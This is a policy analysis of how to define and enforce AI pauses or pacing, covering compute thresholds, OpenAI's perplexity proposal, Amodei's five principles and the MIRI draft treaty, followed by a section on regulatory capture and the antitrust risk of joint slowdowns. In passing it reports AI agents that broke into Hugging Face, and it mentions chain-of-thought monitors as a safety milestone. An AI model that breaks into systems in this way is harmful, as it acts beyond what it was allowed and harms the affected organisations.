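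After three years the divisor is 27, and the same capability needs only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Ho and colleagues' 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which puts the three-year figure between 1.4 × 10^23 and 3.4 × 10^24. They measured how well models predict text, so their estimate leaves out later gains from training models to reason. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement appears only in large models, so a threefold rate may be too fast for small ones.

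Even by the slowest of these estimates, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after three years. An official who used compute to decide which models the pause letter covers would therefore miss such a model.

The thresholds in American law have the same problem. Biden's order of October 2023, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 all use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could do about 20 times as much with 10^26 FLOP by July 2026 as in October 2023. Legislators who copied the number therefore raised the capability at which the duties begin, whether or not they meant to.

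A fixed compute threshold still covers the leading companies, because they use more compute for each new generation of models. It is enough for a government that wants to know who is at the frontier, but it is a poor way to catch a dangerous capability wherever it appears, such as at a smaller firm that develops it two years later.

A literal capability test would have the opposite fault, because it would now cover most commercial models. Google's Gemma 3, publicly downloadable since March 2025, runs on a single processor and beats the original GPT-4 at competition mathematics. The official would also have to choose which tasks to test, since a small model can be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at recalling facts.

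The pause letter set a minimum length for the pause, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the idea made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew what to do with the extra time, and the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The signers did propose using the time to develop shared safety protocols, but they didn't make the end of the pause depend on finishing them. *On The Adolescence of Technology* (thezvi), by a blogger who favours regulation, also calls the letter a mistake and adds that several later proposals set their compute thresholds too low.

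### "Superintelligence" and the end of a ban

The Superintelligence statement defines superintelligence as AI that far outperforms every human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Examiners can test a finished model against that definition, but a ban on development has to take effect before the model is finished. Officials would therefore need a substitute they can measure earlier, such as compute or the kind of research a company is doing. Any substitute will also restrict some systems that would never have become superintelligent.

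The definition may also be too narrow to cover the danger the signers had in mind. A system that was better at hacking than any human but bad at planning a household budget would arguably not qualify, yet it could do enormous damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent by this definition.

The conditions for lifting the ban are even harder to define. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If "broad" consensus means nine experts in ten, opinion would have to change a great deal, and a persistent minority could keep the ban in force permanently.

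Somebody would also have to choose the experts. Most of the leading experts on frontier models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, but a panel that excluded them would have less expertise. The UN's scientific panel could report whether a consensus exists, but it couldn't recommend what to do about it.

"Strong public buy-in" might mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. Polls are the weakest of these, because the answers depend heavily on the wording. The signers also didn't say which public they meant, and Americans could agree to a system whose failure would harm people everywhere.

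### "Pace the frontier of automated AI development"

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the employees' letter "notably careful and slightly vague". Its signers said that the world lacks the tools to pace "frontier-wide progress", which covers all progress at the leading companies, but they asked for tools to pace "the frontier of automated AI development". The second phrase might cover only AI systems that do AI research, so a government could meet the request and still let human researchers advance as fast as they like.

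Several people have since tried to define pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and says this does not mean halting training. The policy analyst Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to flattening a curve, with society choosing to go faster or slower as its defences allow. A company that trained a model carefully but too early could meet Amodei's definition and violate that of Lifland and colleagues.

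Delaying a model's release is also different from pacing, though the two are easy to confuse. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company's capabilities keep growing while it holds a trained model back for safety tests. This matters because American regulation seems to be heading towards release delays.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more measurable version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every hour of processor time it used, label what the work was for, and publish the totals. Pacing would then mean reducing the share used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of the company's compute goes to serving customers. They admit that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. People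 would still have to decide which work counts as capabilities research, even though a study of how models reason, for example, might make them both safer and more capable.

A government can act before there is an agreed definition. According to researchers quoted by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Washington could require American companies to pace their AI development today with little preparation. Congress could adopt a crude rule next year, such as a cap on the compute for a single training run, but it is harder to find a rule that still works when developers adapt to it.

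### Compute caps and a ban in draft

A major advantage of compute over capability is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but advised against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

The EU's AI Act follows roughly this design. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk or change the threshold. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and advise the legislature. If used, these provisions can keep the rules up to date as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

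The most precise proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a long international halt. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Countries would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The halt might last for decades.

The cap of 10^24 operations is a twentieth of what OpenAI probably used to train GPT-4, the pause letter's benchmark. But if the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer could match GPT-4 within that cap less than three years after GPT-4 was trained. The cap would therefore now allow roughly the same capability as the pause letter's benchmark. To account for this, MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and let an international body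 lower the cap.

Such detail makes a proposal easier to oppose. Many universities and small companies own more than 16 of these chips, and they can see from the draft that the rules would apply to them. Winning support for a restriction on research would be even harder. Opponents of a general call to prevent superintelligence have nothing as specific to campaign against.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal regulation.

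The temporary pause partly solves the problem of testing for something nobody has built, because it would apply to today's developers immediately. It is also clear who would end it, since that would take legislation from Congress. But much depends on what counts as "advanced" AI and "comprehensive" regulation. Congress could end the pause by passing a weak law and calling it comprehensive, or leave it in place for years if it deadlocked.

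The permanent ban is stricter than the 2025 statement, whose signers would allow superintelligence once their two conditions were met. Casar has also described his target as "AI too powerful for humans to control". That is a different test from surpassing human intellect, because a fairly unintelligent program might be beyond control if it copied itself across the internet, while a system smarter than any human might still obey every instruction.

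### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out the contents of a possible law for companies at or near the frontier. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". His five principles are:

- companies must assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and must disclose serious incidents;
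- government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk;
- every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors;
- after training a much more capable model, a company must wait before using it to improve the next generation;
- regulators can block the training or use of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

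The wait in the fourth principle would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Gupta reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He proposed no specific thresholds and would let an agency set them. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) summarised his position in June as mandatory testing for models above a compute threshold. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator could use compute to decide which models to test and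 the test results to decide which to block.

These principles are far more specific than anything in the five appeals, and they specify what kind of body would decide. Only the waiting period includes a number. The agency would still have to decide when a model's capabilities are significantly greater, what counts as using it to improve the next one, and when the wait begins. The start is unclear because developers often keep training a model after they begin using it. During the wait, engineers could keep using the previous model.

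Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), supposes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while Amodei's legal version would add 360 to 540. These totals are probably too high, because Häggström assumed that companies make no progress while they wait. He doesn't present six generations as a forecast, and he suspects that it's too many.

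Other critics think the approach is too weak. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, objected that the waiting periods are too short and that companies could still get "dangerously close to the line", Common Dreams reported. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, think judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. If they are right, an agency enforcing a capability threshold could approve a dangerous model in good faith.

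thezvi liked the principles but wanted to know who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. A company could write a report that satisfied the law and told outsiders little. He noted that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Eight days before Amodei's essay, Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models work by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity shows how well they do it, and developers usually report its logarithm:

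log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. OpenAI calculates its scores on its internal code, which the models haven't seen in training. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, each one converts into the probability that the model typically gave the correct token.

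| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity and other measurements to agree on a limit. They would promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Once developers had reached the milestone, they would set the next limit.

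Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it captures efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, such as when a company finds a way to get the same model from a third of the calculation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reproduces a personal comment from an employee of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

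Pachocki was frank about the drawbacks:

- companies test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable;
- a perplexity score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about;
- training a model to reason can improve its abilities dramatically without improving its score;
- nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a tiny change could mean a big jump in intelligence.

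He also doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so a limit there would rest on extrapolation.

His caveat about reasoning is the most serious one for a regulator. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. This may be partly a measurement error, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period. Even so, a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed most of the progress of the next three years. A company under such a limit could leave the underlying model unchanged and put all its effort into reasoning.

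Comparing companies looks more manageable. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test data, with permission, and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies' scores are comparable because they use the same tokens, but Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said other companies might need a measure based on bytes of text.

Pachocki offered a precise way to describe a limit, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out that he set no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed Reuters' observation that he hadn't specified the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

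### The case for vague wording

Eric Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984) that vague goals let people work together even when they would disagree about the details. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could both sign the Superintelligence statement, but they would surely disagree about which agency should enforce it.

Vagueness may appeal to the public as well. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling's *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009) reports survey experiments in which American voters generally didn't punish candidates for taking vague positions. Voters who knew the candidates' parties tended to assume that a vague candidate from their own party agreed with them. Readers of a vague appeal with signers from both parties may likewise assume that it matches their views, although nobody seems to have tested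 that.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a more principled defence in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He argued that judges with incompatible philosophies can often agree on the result of a case, and that they do well to decide it without settling their philosophical differences. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted people worried about present harms and people worried about distant catastrophe to support the same policies, each for their own reasons.

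Sunstein's argument only partly fits the appeals. He describes judges who agree on exactly what should happen but disagree about the reasons, whereas the signers of the Superintelligence statement agreed on a broad aim without specifying what should happen. Sunstein also discussed this second kind of agreement, with constitutions as the standard case, but courts settle what a constitution's phrases mean, and the appeals have no equivalent.

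Laws can also work well with vague terms. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, compared precise rules with open standards such as "drive safely". Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times, while standards suit rare and varied cases. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each new model differs from the last, so Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard that a capable agency applies case by case. American drug law takes a similar approach. Congress required new medicines to be safe and effective and left most of the detail to a regulator.

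Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended early vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argued that AI companies should release their first safety commitments early, while still rough, and improve them with use. He thought critics should look at how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions. The appeals do badly by that standard, because organisers rarely revise a letter once people have signed it. Amodei's second essay, which turned September's three steps into a draft for legislation, is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind.

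### What vagueness costs

Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, was one of the sharpest critics of the Superintelligence statement when it appeared in October 2025. He dismissed it as too vague to turn into policy, and asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe if nobody was allowed to build any. Nine months after the statement appeared, he signed Pacing the Frontier, which is no more precise. The two positions may be consistent, because Pacing the Frontier calls for developing tools, while the Superintelligence statement calls for a ban, which needs a definition much sooner.

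Max Tegmark answered Ball in a public debate that November by comparing the prohibition to the rules for new drugs. A company has to satisfy regulators that a drug is safe before selling it, and the law doesn't list every possible side effect in advance. This is a good reply to the complaint about definitions, but it is weaker on Ball's other objection, because a drug company can test a small dose on volunteers, while there is no agreed way to test superintelligence on a small scale.

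Stuart Russell replied that the statement simply requires adequate safety measures. This reading makes the statement easier to defend, but it also shows how loose the wording is, since one signer can describe the text as a safety requirement while supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill want a permanent ban.

Vague wording lets opponents choose the least attractive reading. Precision gives only limited protection, since the pause letter made the most specific request of the five and its organisers still had to deny that they wanted to ban all AI research. The same thing happened to Pacing the Frontier. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Leicht thinks that as long as nobody knows what pacing means, opponents will keep attacking things its supporters don't want, and supporters will keep promising benefits it can't deliver.

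Vague terms also make it easy to claim compliance. Britain's AI minister rejected a ban on superintelligence partly by arguing that the country already had one in effect. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The company has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks, but without an agreed measure of pacing, outsiders can't judge whether that is a long delay.

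If Congress copied the appeals' wording into a statute, judges might end up deciding what it means. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a company that disliked an agency's definition of superintelligence could ask a judge for a different one. Congress can avoid this by explicitly authorizing the agency to define the term.

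Vagueness has been most useful for gathering signatures and getting quoted. Rishi Sunak could cite the 2023 statement without accepting any particular policy. Vagueness helps less once somebody starts drafting a law, and Leicht warns that policymakers in a hurry will take whatever flawed mechanism is available. Researchers at nonprofits have written several of the proposals, but two of the best-publicised come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which any such law would have to bind. Each company proposed a measure it already applies to its own models.

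## How could safety rules protect established firms?

Companies that help write the rules for their own industry bring knowledge that officials lack, but they can also shape the rules to suit themselves. Economists have studied this danger for more than fifty years. Their theories explain how regulation can protect established firms without bribery, and even when everyone who asked for it was sincere.

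### How a firm can gain from a rule

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get regulation because they want it, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated American airlines since 1938 and had not let any new major carrier start up.

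Stigler attributed this to incentives. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to four companies and costs 100 million customers a dollar each. Each company gains enough to justify hiring lobbyists, but no customer loses enough to have a reason to read the bill. Officials then hear mostly from the companies, so even an honest official who listens to the evidence will get most of it from them.

Capture can also weaken rules. The blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010. The agency had accepted gifts from oil companies and approved inspection reports without scrutiny. A captured AI regulator might likewise leave the leading companies alone instead of shutting out their challengers.

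The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why campaigners and profiteers often want the same law. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because they closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason for the law.

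Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a real coalition of this kind in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists who sincerely wanted cleaner air and producers of high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States both supported requiring new power stations to fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. The requirement also covered stations that burned cleaner western coal, so power companies had less reason to buy it, and the eastern producers kept their customers.

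Similar coalitions have formed around AI. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that large AI developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A good rule would also attract campaigners and some companies, so their shared support doesn't show that audits are a bad idea. A coalition is little more than a reason to read the rule's text closely.

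Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided that the measure raises the market price by more. Suppose a rule costs a large firm 1 cent per unit and a small rival 50 cents. If the rival has to charge more, the large firm may be able to raise its own price by 20 cents without losing customers. It would then earn 19 cents more per unit, even if it complained truthfully about the cost of the rule.

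### Fixed costs and revenue cut-offs

Many safety duties cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes the same experts and equipment whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose tests, reports and audits cost every developer $10 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if firms under $500 million are exempt |
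|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 2% | 0% |
| $501 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm pays a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest. An exemption removes that cost and gives the smallest firm a slight advantage over its larger rivals, but shifts the burden to firms just above the exemption threshold. A company with $501 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin would lose a fifth of its profit by crossing the threshold, and would need about $100 million in extra sales to earn it back.

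Some companies stay small to avoid rules that apply only to larger firms. In a 2016 study, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of French firms just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin. Legislators can weaken this incentive by increasing duties gradually as firms grow. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would set audits and assessments according to a developer's revenue and resources.

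California's SB 53 uses a line of this kind. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figure. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test. A developer would have to meet both of these conditions:

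- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of California's compute threshold;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending condition matters most for competition. A start-up with no product that spent $1.5 billion a year on research would avoid California's heaviest duties, but Anthropic's framework would cover it. Covering it makes sense for safety, because a model can be dangerous before its developer has sold anything. But it also extends the rules to the leading companies' best-funded challengers.

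WIRED asked Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, about this. He found it hard to imagine a start-up reaching the revenue threshold. WIRED replied that a few promising ones arguably could meet the thresholds, since developing a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars. Spending on that scale also makes the burden easier to bear. For a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research, $10 million is less than 1% of that spending.

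The fixed-cost argument is therefore strong against a rule that applies to everyone but fairly weak against these cut-offs, because compliance would have to cost far more than $10 million to determine which firms can afford to compete at the frontier.

### What happened to small suppliers under the GDPR

Exempting a small firm from a rule doesn't guarantee that customers will buy from it. The best-measured example comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect in May 2018.

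Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Much of the rise came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The websites themselves chose to keep the larger suppliers, perhaps because they trusted them to comply with the law.

By the end of 2018, both the use of suppliers and market concentration had returned overall to roughly their earlier levels, but the change persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also applies to companies of nearly every size, so the 17% figure is a poor forecast for a law with a $500 million cut-off.

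A second study found a bigger effect on new entrants. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. But a privacy law changes how an app can make money, and an audit of catastrophic risks wouldn't do that for most AI products.

A hospital or bank might insist on a model that has passed an official audit, even if the law exempts smaller AI developers from having one. Voluntary certification, such as California's SB 813 proposed, could then become compulsory in practice, because an exempt firm would have to pay for an audit or lose the sale.

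### Restrictions that a cut-off doesn't cure

Some rules can protect incumbents even when small firms pay nothing to comply. Limits on open-weight models are the clearest example. A start-up below every revenue threshold in the rules may build its product on a model that a much larger company has published. If legal risk makes the larger company stop publishing its models, the start-up has to pay for access to models from firms it hopes to compete with.

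The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July 2026, could protect established firms. WLRN reports that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems. A company that sells access through its own servers can do that in minutes, but a company can't shut down a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

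Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued more broadly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such limits would leave the most powerful AI to organisations rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it, and that those organisations could become more powerful than any state. Yet anybody can use a published model for any purpose, which helps small firms but also creates the danger. No revenue cut-off can separate that benefit from the danger. Legislators have to decide whether a particular model is dangerous enough to justify the loss of competition.

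Licensing protects established firms through delay and through the licensing agency's discretion. Suppose a developer needs the agency's permission to release a model, and permission takes six months. A start-up that has nothing to sell and spends $20 million a month would spend $120 million while it waited, whereas an established company would keep selling its previous model. The agency would also need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that hold licences.

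Slowing AI development could also preserve the current ranking of companies, depending on how the rule works. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same rate. If the government bars companies from going beyond the leader's current level for a year, the follower catches up after six months. If it halves everyone's speed instead, the follower needs twelve months to reach that level, so the leader's advantage doubles from six months to twelve.

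A leading company that cared only about its position would therefore prefer a limit on the pace of development to a cap on capability. Dario Amodei's proposals include a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve the next one, which works like a limit on pace, and a power to block models beyond a certain capability, which works more like a cap. Even a cap would let today's leaders keep their customers and data centres, and it would rule out a sudden leap by a start-up with a better idea.

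### Is AI especially prone to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture by the companies it regulates. The claim is plausible, because regulators depend on companies for technical knowledge and public alarm creates demand for quick action. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites both factors when it applies Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. In that theory, sincere campaigners and businesses that would profit support the same rules. The institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but says the effect on competition can be the same whether or not they are.

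R Street adds competitive pressure as a motive. It estimates that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, with about ten more close behind. Firms under that much pressure have a lot to gain from rules that slow their rivals, and start-ups that don't exist yet can't lobby against those rules.

These arguments show that companies could influence AI rules, but not whether they would weaken the rules or use them to burden competitors. A company that knows more than its regulator can do either with equal ease. The people who watch the process most closely mostly expect companies' influence to weaken the rules.

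Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* Their interviewees worked in Congress, universities, a foundation and think tanks in the United States and Europe, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each looked at a table of ways an industry can influence policy and picked the ones they considered most important for AI.

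| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money or computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or release only the flattering ones |
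| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and friendly relationships |

One think-tank expert thought that companies' voluntary safety policies "essentially set the agenda for regulation", because legislators start from what the companies already do. This kind of influence is harder to notice than donations and gifts, which came up as important in only four interviews.

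Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. An economist in that group thought that regulatory barriers to entry didn't apply when a training run cost a billion dollars. A think-tank executive said that companies weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't turned AI into a successful business. The executive's reason is less convincing now, because a framework with a $500 million revenue threshold presupposes that some companies earn more than that from AI.

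A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to pay to catch up. This motive is much closer to Salop and Scheffman's theory. Another interviewee thought that some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews predate SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Wei and colleagues set out to study harmful influence, so they said little about when a company's advice improves a rule.

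AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* gives a larger count, but of something different. It examined 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and found 249 cases that fitted its list of 27 capture patterns. The number depends on what reporters chose to cover, and a company can follow one of these patterns without changing any policy.

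### Why an agreed slowdown could be illegal

A slowdown would work best if all the leading companies joined it. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But rivals who agree to produce less run a serious risk of violating American competition law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a pause might fall into that group because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

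The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies probably won't pause much. A formal contract to pause together carries the greatest legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

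Companies could make a pause hold through commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these measures would also be good evidence in court that an unlawful agreement exists.

Safety concerns may not be a valid defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it contradicted the Sherman Act's premise that competition is good.

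Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. He doubts that a company's lawyers would take that risk. Losing defendants pay three times the damage they caused, customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has no objection.

Felstead proposes two ways to address the antitrust risk of a joint pause. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Or Congress could order developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of conspiring. Felstead prefers the statute but thinks it is less likely in the near term.

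### The Banks-Schiff bill

Congress has been considering a narrower proposal. On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a matching effort in the House by Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The bill defines the risks on which companies could cooperate, including theft of a model by a hostile country, help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and loss of control over critical infrastructure.

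According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office, the act would let companies share information about adversarial threats and help each other respond. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof if anyone challenged it.

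It is less clear whether the bill would permit a slowdown. In listing what companies may do, the one-page summary mentions only information and assistance. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, an outside summary, also describes a pathway for "limited delays or restrictions". If PolicyRisk is right, the companies could probably hold back a particular model that helped people make weapons. A general agreement to slow progress would be much harder to fit within the listed risks, though lawyers could try to justify one on the grounds that almost any frontier model has some potential to assist a cyberattack.

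The bill's supporters include the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, and the campaign group Encode AI. Sunny Gandhi, one of Encode's directors, argued in the announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) that if companies could coordinate without legal risk, they would no longer have an excuse for staying silent about threats.

Commercial and security interests overlap most on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. An article in Just Security argued that Chinese companies use distillation to stay close behind American ones, and that fear of antitrust law stops American companies from resisting together. The article acknowledged that rivalry between the companies may also limit their cooperation. Stopping distillation would protect national security if the copied model were dangerous,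 but it would protect the leading companies' profits either way. The bill reduces the concern about protecting profits by covering only theft and distillation connected to hostile countries.

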